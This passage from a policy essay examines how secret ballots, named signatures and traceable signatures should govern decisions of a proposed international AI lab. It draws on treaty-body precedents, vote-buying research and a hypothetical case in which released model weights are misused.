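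| 1987–1992 (three) | A majority had to agree in an open vote | 0 | 0 |
| 1994–2010 (seven) | Ten parties had to second the request | 69 | 9.9 |

In 1994 Zimbabwe explained why nobody had obtained a secret ballot under the majority rule. It said that delegations faced pressure to vote a certain way, and that supporting a secret ballot made others suspect they meant to vote differently. The parties responded by adopting the ten-seconder rule.

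The jump from none to almost ten per conference shows that many states would use secrecy once it became easy to obtain. SSN points out that the parties had changed both the number of supporters needed and the open vote on the request at the same time, so the figures cannot show which change mattered more. They also don't show whether secrecy changed any result. States used secret ballots mostly for decisions about valuable goods, over which both traders and conservationists lobby hard. According to CITES, all but one of the secret ballots from 1994 to 2002 concerned marine animals, elephants or mahogany.

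In 2000 Kenya, which opposes the ivory trade, objected to influence from other governments as well as from campaign groups. In 2002 Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba, Guinea, Namibia and South Africa defended secret ballots as protection against undue pressure. The United States had argued in 1994 that a delegation answers to its own country and so doesn't need to vote in secret. It promised to publish its own votes, as did Australia and, more surprisingly, Zimbabwe.

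The parties to CITES debated their secret ballot rule in Bangkok in 2013. The European Union argued that secret ballots made it impossible to tell whether parties were applying the treaty's agreed criteria for protecting a species. Mexico and Chile wanted any request for a secret ballot to need the support of at least a third of the parties present. China and Japan answered that the existing rule balanced transparency with democracy, according to CITES's *Summary record of the second plenary session* (2013). Japan said that secret ballots let states vote freely, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

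The chair had ruled that a simple majority could change the rules. Japan appealed, and the parties supported the appeal by 71 votes to 56, so every amendment needed a two-thirds majority. CITES's *Summary record of the fourth plenary session* (2013) gives the results.

| Proposed change | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require 40 seconders | 67 | 60 | 4 |
| Require a simple majority | 62 | 62 | 5 |
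| Require 25 seconders | 41 | 91 | 1 |
| Require a third of the parties present | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| Ban secret votes on whether to vote secretly | 67 | 50 | 11 |

Three of the five proposals had more supporters than opponents and failed only because of Japan's successful appeal. The parties held all of these votes in secret at China's request, so it is not known which governments voted to keep the secret ballot.

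The seconders had less privacy, because the chair read out their names. Between 25 and 35 parties seconded China's requests, whereas at least 50 voted in secret against each proposed restriction. Some governments may have wanted secrecy without being seen to ask for it. Others may not have seconded the requests because ten seconders were enough.

A working group reconsidered the question in 2018 but split about equally and left the rule unchanged, according to CITES's *Review of the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2018). Secrecy has not always favored trade. At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, the parties voted by secret ballot to reject southern African proposals to reopen limited trade in rhino horn and ivory, according to Down To Earth's *Global South drives critical changes and shapes global wildlife trade policies*.

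### Russia's request in the General Assembly

In October 2022, Ukraine asked the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Russia wanted a secret ballot, arguing that because of Western lobbying "it may be very difficult if positions are expressed publicly" (DW, *UN members condemn Russia's annexations of Ukrainian regions*, 2022).

Albania acted first by proposing a recorded vote. Its delegate called Russia's plan for a secret ballot a threat to transparency and said that the Assembly had never held one on such a question, only on venues. UN News' *UN General Assembly demands Russia reverse course on ‘attempted illegal annexation’* (2022) reports that she also warned of a "dangerous precedent" for matters of peace and security. The Assembly agreed to a recorded vote by 107 to 13, with 39 abstentions.

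Russia then tried to have the rule on voting methods suspended. The Assembly's president treated this as an attempt to reopen a settled question. Members upheld his ruling by 100 votes to 14 and refused to reconsider by 104 to 16, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Up Draft Resolution Condemning Russian Federation’s Annexation*. Two days later they condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

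At least 36 of the 143 governments that condemned Russia had therefore not voted for Albania's motion. Many may have been absent on the first day, while others may have disliked the annexations but wanted to keep secret ballots available for future votes. The result can't show how many of the 143 were yielding to the West, or how many of the 35 were afraid of Russia. A secret ballot could have moved votes in either direction.

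Russia, like Japan, asked for secrecy on a question where it expected open voting to hurt it. That is a reason to distrust Russia's motives, but other governments may still have felt pressure. The 2022 vote also suggests that a body is unlikely to grant secrecy in the middle of a dispute, because by then everyone can guess whom it would help. Members of a joint lab would have to decide whether votes are secret before they knew which side of a dispute they would be on.

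### The shipping vote of October 2025

The clearest recent case of open pressure occurred at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its Net-Zero Framework combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 and planned to adopt it formally in October.

On 10 October, a week before the expected vote, three members of the US cabinet published a joint statement against the framework. They said the United States was considering measures against countries that supported it, including blocking their ships from US ports or charging them extra fees, restricting visas for the ships' crews, and imposing sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, complained of "intimidatory tactics" and offered to support any threatened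 country, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* described growing reports of bullying.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed that the committee adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, so the committee did not vote on the framework itself. Each government's vote was visible. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported the same day that Brazil and Denmark had voted against the delay, that Greece, Cyprus and Japan had abstained, and that some of the 57 governments in favour had backed the framework in April.

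At least 14 of April's 63 supporters did not vote to go ahead in October, but they should not all be counted as yielding to American threats. Greece and Cyprus have large shipping industries to protect, and Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* noted that they broke with most of the European Union. Some governments may have preferred a delay to a narrow win. The Maritime Executive reported that, under the organization's rules, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, blamed delaying tactics by the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers.

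Even so, the American statement depended on open voting, because the United States could not single out a country's ships for supporting the framework without knowing that the country had supported it. A secret ballot in October would have helped only a little, because many governments had already made their positions known in April and in the debates. To protect them, the organization would have had to keep positions secret from the start, including in the speeches.

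The pressure continued in 2026. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the United States and several oil-producing countries pushed to weaken the framework at talks in September, but it remained largely intact. At the end of November, however, the organization gave its regular committee the day reserved for the postponed vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

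The meeting ended on 4 December without a vote. The secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the new text weakens the measures that governments had approved in 2025.

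Avoiding a vote lets hesitant governments keep their positions private, much as a secret ballot would. But it also lets a few determined opponents delay a decision. Most countries still supported the core of the IMO's shipping framework when a handful blocked it, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). A joint lab that replaced open votes with consensus to protect its weaker members would run the same risk, and some of its decisions would be too urgent for such a delay.

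### Rewards and punishments for visible votes

Disputes over procedure show what governments fear, and economists have tried to measure whether states receive money for their votes. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, uses the fact that most Council members are elected for two years and then leave. If powerful states pay for votes, a poor country's aid should rise when it joins the Council and fall when it leaves.

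"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" compares the aid countries received during their years on the Council with the aid they received in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001. While a country was on the Council, its American aid rose by 59% and its aid from the United Nations by 8%. A typical developing country received about $16 million more a year from the United States. The American increase was about $45 million in years when the Council was often in the news and its votes were presumably worth more. Aid began to rise around a country's election, and the increase disappeared soon after its term ended.

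A country's needs are unlikely to rise and fall with its Council term, so they don't easily explain the timing of the payments. But the study doesn't measure whether the payments changed votes. Washington may have bought votes, rewarded governments that would have supported it anyway, or paid for goodwill in negotiations before the vote. The study also can't compare open votes with secret ones, because the Council votes openly on resolutions.

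Governments can also be punished for their votes. In November 1990 Yemen voted against the resolution that authorized war against Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States cut off an aid program of about $70 million. The threat worked as a warning to other governments only because Yemen's vote was public.

Japan has also been accused of buying support for whaling. Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak, in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007), compared Japanese aid with votes in the Whaling Commission and found that countries receiving aid were more likely to vote with Japan. It is harder to tell which caused which here than in the Security Council, because no fixed rotation decides who receives aid or who joins the commission. Japan may have paid countries to agree with it, or given more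 to fishing nations that already did.

For a joint lab, the Security Council is the better comparison because it is small and its decisions can bind states. The size of the payments is less comparable, because sixteen million dollars matters to a poor country's budget but not to Germany's or Japan's. Anyone who wanted to influence those founders would have to use trade, military protection or access to the model itself, which are harder to measure than aid and may never appear in data.

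### How to buy a committee for almost nothing

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that the price of buying a decision can be close to zero, even when a majority dislikes it. The briber promises a large bribe to each voter but pays it only if that voter's vote turns out to be decisive.

Suppose a company wants the nine founders to release a model. Six votes are enough, and the release would cost each founder $10 million. The company promises $11 million to any founder whose yes vote decides the result, and $1,000 to any founder who votes yes if the result would have been the same without that vote.

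| Other founders voting yes | What a yes vote changes | Founder's gain from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | Nothing, since the proposal fails anyway | $1,000 |
| Exactly five | The proposal passes instead of failing | $11 million minus $10 million |
| Six or more | Nothing, since the proposal passes anyway | $1,000 |

In every row, a founder does better by voting yes, whatever it expects the others to do, so all nine vote yes. Because the proposal would have passed with eight votes, no founder's vote was decisive, and the company does not have to pay the $11 million. It pays $9,000 in total for a decision that costs the founders $90 million.

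Threats can work in the same way. A powerful ally could threaten to punish any founder that votes no, and it would never have to carry out the threat if every founder gave in. The United States made this kind of threat in its statement on shipping, although it did not limit its threats to decisive votes.

The scheme works only if the voters believe the company buying their votes, and the company can see who voted yes and whether each vote was decisive. A receipt-free secret ballot would therefore prevent it, but hiding the signatures would not, because founders would still have receipts that prove how they voted.

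Publishing the total would also let the buyer make payment depend on it. The company could offer every founder $1,000 if the vote were nine to nothing. A founder that expected the other eight to vote yes could not stop the release by voting no and would only lose the money. This offer is less reliable than the original one, because a founder that expected exactly five others to vote yes would still vote no. Announcing only that the proposal had passed would rule out this offer.

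A lab with named signatures could unintentionally make bribery harder. If the combiner stops at six contributions and nobody sees the rest, the company can't tell whether a seventh founder was ready to sign, so it can't tell which signers were decisive. It may then have to pay all six the large bribe.

The basic model assumes that voters care about the result but not about how they voted. Dal Bó also considered voters who do care how they voted, and the buyer has to pay them more. A government is in this position if its citizens would be furious to see it approve a dangerous release. Open voting therefore lowers the price of a vote by letting the buyer check what it is paying for, but also raises the price by making the seller answer to its own public. The second effect is strong only where the public is watching and cares, which is more likely for the release of a model than for a technical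 order to change a chip's settings.

### Votes sold in secret

A secret ballot hides a delegate's vote from the delegate's own government as well as from foreign ones. Zimbabwe's opponents in CITES raised this concern when they said that delegations answer to their capitals. A delegate could follow private convictions, return a personal favor or take a bribe, and then report home that the vote went as instructed.

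*When UN Elections Were Once Tainted by Trade-Offs* (Deen, 2026) collects stories from decades of reporting on the United Nations. Before one important election, a Western European country offered free Mediterranean cruises in return for votes. In another, diplomats supposedly received Swiss watches and oil shares. Deen presents some of these anecdotes as rumors, but the gifts went to individuals rather than to their countries. Governments also break promises in secret ballots. When Australia lost an election for a Security Council seat in 1996, its ambassador, Richard Butler, blamed states that had pledged their votes and then withheld them.

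Secret ballots help prevent bribery because a bribed voter can lie about their vote, but they help less if the buyer has another reason to trust the voter. The executive committee of FIFA, world football's governing body, awarded the 2018 and 2022 World Cups by secret ballot in December 2010. US prosecutors later alleged that several members had taken or been offered bribes for their votes. The members had known one another for years and expected to do business again, so a buyer had reason to believe them without seeing a ballot paper. FIFA later let its full membership choose the host, and in 2018 it published how each national association had voted.

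A committee of football officials is a poor model for governments in many ways, but it is worryingly close in size to a joint lab. A lab could reduce the risk of an official taking a bribe by letting each founder send two officials into the voting booth, so that neither could sell the vote alone. This would restore the government's control over its delegate without showing the vote to other states, but it would not stop a government from selling its own vote.

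Deen also reports that some diplomats leave the hall during open votes, and are recorded as absent, when they do not want to anger Western donors or have received no instructions. An Italian ambassador called this the "toilet factor". Sri Lanka's foreign ministry is said to have told new delegates to watch the Yugoslav and Indian ambassadors during surprise votes and to follow them if they hurried out. Leaving lets a small state avoid taking sides with few consequences. Under a 6-of-9 key threshold, an absence counts against the proposal, so a founder's allies would have more reason to bring the absent state back to vote.

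### What publicity did to debate at the Federal Reserve

Pressure can also change what people say before they vote. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. In 1993 its members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts of their meetings, and under pressure from Congress the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. Until then, members had believed that nobody outside would read their exact words.

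The researchers analyzed the transcripts from 1987 to 2006 with software that sorts text into topics. They compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993, on the theory that newcomers had more of a reputation to build. Newcomers prepared better, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the state of the economy. But when the committee turned to its decision, they asked fewer questions, interacted less with their colleagues and stayed closer to the chairman's themes.

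To judge whether the good or bad effect was larger, the researchers checked whether other members later took up topics a speaker had raised. By this measure the newcomers became more influential, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of open argument.

The study is weak evidence for either side about voting, because the committee already published the names of members who dissented and the reform only made the debate public. The members also feared embarrassment rather than trade sanctions. But the study shows that people change their behavior once they expect publication, even if it is five years away. A joint lab that planned to reveal its signers after a delay should expect the same.

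### The records that secret ballots don't leave

Kuziemko and Werker could study the Security Council because they knew who sat on it and when. Miller and Dolšak could match aid to votes because the Whaling Commission recorded how each member had voted. Nobody can do this for a true secret ballot, so the evidence of vote buying comes almost entirely from open votes. That would be the case even if secret votes were bought just as often.

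Comparing the totals of open and secret votes doesn't show whether open voting exposes states to pressure. States ask for secrecy when they expect trouble, as they did over ivory and mahogany, so the secret votes would have been unusual even if everyone had voted openly. A fairer test would have the same members vote on similar questions, with each ballot made open or secret at random. If support for a powerful member's proposals was regularly lower in the secret votes, pressure would be the most likely explanation. But a body with nine members that votes a few times a year would need many years to collect enough results.

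The founders could get state-level data sooner if they used traceable signatures and opened them all after a fixed delay. Researchers could then check whether trade deals or aid had followed particular votes. But the founders would know when they voted that their names would eventually be revealed, so the data would show how states vote when secrecy is temporary, not when it is permanent.

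## Which decisions of a joint AI lab need which property

A joint lab can choose among the four views separately for each kind of decision. For example, it could publish which states authorized the release of a model's weights and still elect its director by secret ballot. Treaty bodies vary their voting rules by subject, though they more often change the size of the required majority than who may see the votes.

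### Proposals that leave the question open

Forethought's draft treaty lists nine major decisions. The members would choose the company to develop the model, set limits on its constitution (the document that describes how the model should behave), and decide when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to pass the intellectual property to private companies. They would also decide whether to exclude a country that wants to join, whether a non-member is in good standing, how to amend the treaty and how to enforce it.

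The other founders' votes matter mainly on these nine questions. Forethought's core idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give those founders meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

Forethought specifies the majority for each kind of decision but not who may see the votes. Its survey of 18 bodies, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), compares how they weight votes and what majorities they require, but doesn't discuss secret or recorded ballots. The survey does show where secrecy would be pointless. ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, requires unanimity to elect its director-general, so a successful election reveals that no member opposed the winner.

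*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. The article that sets up the council has no rule on who may see its members' votes. With two members, a secret ballot would hide little. A decision that passes has the consent of both, and if one fails, a member that supported it knows that the other refused. Outsiders, however, wouldn't know which member refused.

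A lab that copied these texts would leave the question to its engineers. Standard threshold signatures do not reveal who signed, so the lab might end up with secret authorizations that no government asked for.

### Chip rules that states sign

*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes a scheme closer to a cryptographic voting rule. Each AI chip would have a security processor that enforces rules on what the chip may compute. A rule might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had signed the update. No state could then suddenly leave the agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips.

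In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into each chip, and every approver must sign every update. An update expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip then locks down unless its owner installs a newer one. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones, so that one approver can't shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

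Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority change the rules. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, other states could write rules aimed at a single country, for instance by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that country.

The paper doesn't discuss whether the signatures should name the approvers, but its voting rule largely settles this for new rules. If every approver must sign, a valid update proves that they all did, so a private threshold signature wouldn't hide who approved it.

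Extensions are different because they need only a majority, and Aarne and Petrie describe how a few approvers could abuse them. All the approvers sign a stricter update, but some also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using it in their own data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists. Possible remedies include requiring more signatures for an extension, making chips prove which version they run, and keeping each approver's key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting versions.

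Named signatures would add another deterrent, since anyone who found a secret extension could see who had signed it. In a very small group, hiding the signatures would not protect the signers anyway. With three approvers and a threshold of two, an approver that did not sign would know that the other two had. With five approvers and a threshold of three, it would know only that the signers were one of four possible groups. But named signatures deter nobody if the extension stays hidden in one country's data centers, so the chips should also require proof that the extension appears in a public log.

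Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc and share the role of one approver. The major states could then sign by name, while the bloc would use a private threshold signature to hide which of its members signed. This would give the most secrecy, at least from outsiders, to the states least able to resist retaliation.

### Five tests

Acts that the lab cannot undo, or for which a state may have to answer in court, need a record of who approved them. Traceable signatures can also provide this record if the tracing key survives and its holders agree to use it.

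The risk of retaliation favors secrecy, but small bodies can offer less of it because fewer possible quorums could have authorized an action. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A body of that size with a threshold of 20 would have about ten million possible quorums, compared with 84 for the nine founders of Forethought's lab.

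Outsiders may also need to verify an authorization. All four views can let them check that enough states or keyholders approved an action, but only named signatures let them check which ones approved it without anyone's help. Finally, some decisions must be made quickly. A computer can sign an order in a fraction of a second, whereas a secret ballot needs delegates to vote and trustees to open the result.

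When these considerations conflict, the lab should usually give the most weight to whether it can undo the act, because nobody can recall a released model, while an ally's anger may pass. This is a value judgment, and a small state that depends on that ally for its defense might reject it.

The tests apply separately to the vote and the authorization. Suppose four founders block a release that the United States wants. They are the most likely targets of retaliation. A secret ballot held before anyone is asked to sign protects them, but a private signature can't, because a failed proposal produces no signature.

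| Decision | Can the lab undo it? | Might a state answer for it in law? | Risk of retaliation | What must outsiders verify? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | No | Yes | High | Who approved it | Weeks or months |
| Decrypting weights for a training run | Only if the chips never release a readable copy | If a copy leaks | Low for routine runs | Little, though members and inspectors need the names | Days |
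| Deploying a model | Mostly, by withdrawing access | If it causes harm | High | That enough founders approved and the model passed its tests | Weeks |
| Changing chip rules | Yes, with another update | Possibly | High for small states | That the update is valid | Weeks, or days for a security flaw |
| Finding a state in breach | The finding, but not all its effects | Yes | Very high | The reasons and the result | Days or weeks |
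| Electing a director | Yes, when the term ends | Unlikely | Moderate | That the count is correct | Months |
| Emergency stop | Yes, by restarting | Unlikely | High for a founder that acts alone | Nothing until afterwards | Minutes |

The next table gives the arrangement that seems to fit each decision best. The choices are inferences, because none of these proposals matches kinds of secrecy to kinds of decision. Only the secret ballot for choosing a director has a long history in treaty bodies.

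| Decision | Vote | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | Secret ballot | Six named founders, published |
| Decrypting weights for a training run | No separate ballot | Six named founders, shown to members and auditors |
| Deploying a model | Secret ballot | Traceable private signature |
| Changing chip rules | No separate ballot | Named approvers, with small states signing as a bloc |
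| Finding a state in breach | Secret ballot on a text that gives reasons | Officials announce the result |
| Electing a director | Secret ballot | None |
| Emergency stop | None | One hidden but traceable founder to stop, six named founders to restart |

### Releasing and decrypting the weights

The founding states that approve a release should sign it by name. If their signatures were fully private, people harmed by the release could question only the lab. If the signatures were traceable, victims would need the tracing key, and the cooperation of whoever holds it, to learn which states had signed. If the states voted in secret and officials held the keys and carried out the result, the record would name only those officials.

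A secret ballot before signing would address much of the worry about pressure. A founder that fears Washington could vote no and say it had voted yes. Founders would be asked to sign only if the motion passed, and the release would still need six named signatures. States that consented could therefore be held accountable, while states that blocked a release would stay anonymous. This difference is reasonable here because a blocked release leaves the weights locked.

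This protection ends once the motion passes. If five founders have signed and the order needs a sixth, everyone can see which four are holding out, and an ally can pressure them. The treaty should leave each founder free to refuse at this stage, but that wouldn't stop the pressure. Traceable signatures would protect the holdouts better, because they could hide them from everyone except the combiner.

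Decrypting weights for a training run needs six founders' key shares, but it is not on Forethought's list of major decisions. Scher and colleagues would require more paperwork for runs above a set amount of computing. A country would have to report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China could each demand changes, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it began, so the record would name both states.

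A joint lab could use an order that names six founders and show it only to members and auditors. If a copy of the weights later leaked, investigators would know which states had opened the file and why. Private signatures would hide this information from them, and with traceable signatures they would need a legal process to get it during an urgent search. A secret ballot before every run would slow the lab's daily work.

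The weakness of this arrangement is that a founder's fellow members would see its name, and it probably has more to fear from them than from the public. This matters little for routine runs, but a run to train a military system might provoke much more anger, so the lab could treat it like a deployment.

### Deploying a model and changing chip rules

A lab that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights and can cut off access if something goes wrong. But the commercial stakes may be large enough that companies and governments want to punish whoever approved or blocked the deployment. Traceable private signatures suit this kind of decision. Named signatures would expose the signers of every deployment, including the harmless ones. With fully private signatures, or a secret ballot whose result keyholders carry out, nobody could identify the states that approved a harmful deployment.

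On the day a model is deployed, test results are more useful to outsiders than the names of those who signed the deployment order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorize high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training. A joint lab could attach such results to its deployment order and still hide who signed it.

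A deployment can hurt people without breaking any rule. If a model put many people out of work, a court might never have grounds to open the signature, and voters would never learn whether their government had approved the deployment.

Changes to chip rules affect owners everywhere, including in countries without a vote. If every approver must sign, private or traceable signatures would add complexity without hiding who signed. For a major state, the main attraction of Aarne and Petrie's plan is that nobody can reprogram its chips without its signature. It would lose that protection if it left the keys to others.

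However, naming approvers makes a stolen key harder to replace. If a thief stole one approver's private key, every chip in the world would need a new public key. A threshold scheme could avoid this by refreshing its members' shares.

### Judging a state and electing a director

A government that loses access to AI-related trade will want to know who voted against it, so the members of a joint lab should vote secretly on whether a state has broken the rules. The text they vote on should include the evidence and the reasons, so that the decision is explained, unlike the ICAO Council's decision in the dispute with Qatar. If the treaty obliges every member to apply the penalty, a state can enforce it without revealing how it voted.

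Named or traceable signatures would help the accused state pursue individual members, but to challenge the decision itself, the state mainly needs the reasons for it. Private signatures would hide the names from the public, but each signer would still have a receipt it could sell as proof that it signed. The main argument against the secret ballot is that it would also protect a member that voted out of spite or commercial interest, and that the accused state could never prove that member's vote had decided the result.

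Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Since the council decides by consensus and the draft makes no exception for an accused member, a finding against the United States or China would seem to need that country's consent.

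The same draft lets states sabotage or destroy another country's AI facilities as a last resort, but they must publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions under which they will stop. That requirement is a good reason to use secret findings only for penalties such as trade restrictions, since a state that uses force should do so under its own name.

The lab can elect its director by secret ballot, as other treaty bodies do, because the winner will have power over states that supported someone else. A bad choice lasts only until the end of the term. No state needs to use a key share, so the lab doesn't have to choose a type of signature for this vote. Named votes would make it easier to catch officials who sold their votes, and FIFA's history suggests that vote-selling is a real danger in a small electorate. Scher and colleagues would limit the damage from a bad choice by letting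 their council recall the director-general during the four-year term.

### Stopping a system in an emergency

Under Forethought's plan, every founder's leaders have access to the kill switches, so none needs a vote to stop a data center. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, Forethought suggests an alternative that the United States might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A pause should be much easier to order than the destruction of chips, which is permanent and hard to hide, because a lab can reverse a pause within hours.

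A founder that notices something wrong in an American data center may hesitate to interrupt an expensive run if its name will appear on the order. Letting a single founder order a stop anonymously would reduce that hesitation, and a tracer could still identify the founder if the stop turned out to be malicious. An ordinary group signature would be enough, since only one founder has to sign. Named orders would be just as fast, but founders would be more reluctant to issue them. A secret ballot would take too long. If orders were fully private, a hostile founder could stop the lab repeatedly without being identified.

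The states could also leave emergencies to an official. Scher and colleagues would let their director-general immediately change certain limits on training and research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so governments would not have to take a position during the crisis. But one official may be asleep, under arrest or loyal to the wrong government, so the founders would probably also want the power to stop the lab themselves.

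The engineers need to know what danger the founder saw, but they can't ask a founder who is unnamed. The founder could attach an explanation, but if its intelligence service had discovered the danger, the details might reveal which founder it was. Without those details, the staff might restart the system too soon.

Restarting should therefore require six named founders. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a similar check in a system for halting AI agents. The test used three identified people with signing keys and 1,000 generated events for each of seven scenarios. The verifier rejected every order that had too few signatures and detected an attempt to count one person's key twice. It also distinguished missing signatures from invalid ones, so an operator could tell an absent signer from a possible attack. The test did not cover whether real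 governments would answer in time.

### Disputes over which rule applies

If a lab has different secrecy rules for different decisions, its founders will argue about which rule applies. Suppose most founders want to install a model on a friendly government's own servers. The signers stay hidden if this counts as a deployment, but their names become public if it counts as a release. States have fought over procedure like this at CITES and in the General Assembly. A single rule for all decisions would avoid such disputes and be easier to build into the lab's controllers.

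A single rule for all decisions would serve some of them badly. Naming the states on every vote and signature would expose those that blocked a release. If the states did everything by secret ballot, they could not stop a dangerous run in time, and no government would be accountable for releasing weights.

The lab can reduce the arguments if it defines its categories by physical effect. Any order that lets a readable copy of the weights leave the lab's chips would count as a release, whatever it is called. In doubtful cases, the controller would require named signatures. International bodies already work under rules at least as complicated. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, decides procedural questions by simple majority. According to Forethought's survey, substantive questions require two thirds of all members and a majority in each of four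 groups, and distributing benefits requires unanimity.

Most of the other items on Forethought's list resemble decisions in the table. Limits on a model's constitution are standing rules, like those on chips, so named approval suits them. Companies competing for the development contract would have good reason to bribe or punish voters, which favors a secret ballot, as in the election of a director. A secret ballot on amendments would hide little, because governments usually have to defend treaty changes openly at home.

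### A disputed release

Suppose the United States proposes releasing the weights of an older model so that universities can study it. Forethought's draft treaty defines a safe model as one that developers have tested extensively and that cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. The motion therefore includes a test report, the reasons for the release and a fingerprint of the file to be released. The founders vote by secret ballot, and the screen shows only that the motion has passed. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan then sign the order, but Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea do not.

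Nine months later, criminals use a modified copy to shut down hospitals in Chile. Chile's government alleges that the lab skipped a required test and that some of the founders knew. The signature determines what people can find out.

| Who is asking | Named signers | Traceable private signature |
|---|---|---|
| The public, on the day of the release | Which six founders signed, and the text they approved | That six founders signed the text |
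| Canada's parliament | Proof that Canada's key signed | What the government chooses to tell it |
| Germany's parliament | Proof that Germany's key did not sign, but not why | What the government chooses to tell it |
| An investigator, at first | The six names | 84 possible quorums, before any other evidence |
| An investigator, after a successful trace | Nothing new, since no trace is needed | The same six names, with proof |

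When the signers are named, a Canadian member of parliament can check the signature on a laptop the same afternoon. The minister can't deny that Canada's key was used to sign, though she can claim that someone stole the key. The member can then ask the minister why she approved a release with a test missing from the report. A German member can confirm that Germany's key wasn't used but will have to ask the government why.

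With a traceable signature, both parliaments depend on their ministers to tell them whether their country signed. After the attack, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea would probably announce that they had not signed. If Canada falsely denied signing too, four governments would be denying it when only three had not signed, and the public would know that at least one was lying but not which. Canada's parliament could demand the government's records, but a government that had lied about signing might also withhold them.

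The investigator would have to ask for a trace. If the lab has split the tracing key between a court and any three founders, the three that didn't sign could supply the founders' part. The court hearing might take months, although the trace itself would take less than a second to compute. If the court refused, Chile could still pursue the lab, but it would have no proof of which members to pursue along with the lab.

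The court might also require evidence that the release broke the treaty before agreeing to a trace. If the missing test is obvious from the published report, Chile can provide that evidence. If the lab falsified the report and a few governments knew, the proof may be in those governments' files, and the investigator can't tell whose files to request without the signers' names. If the signers were named, the investigator could send the first six requests the day after the attack.
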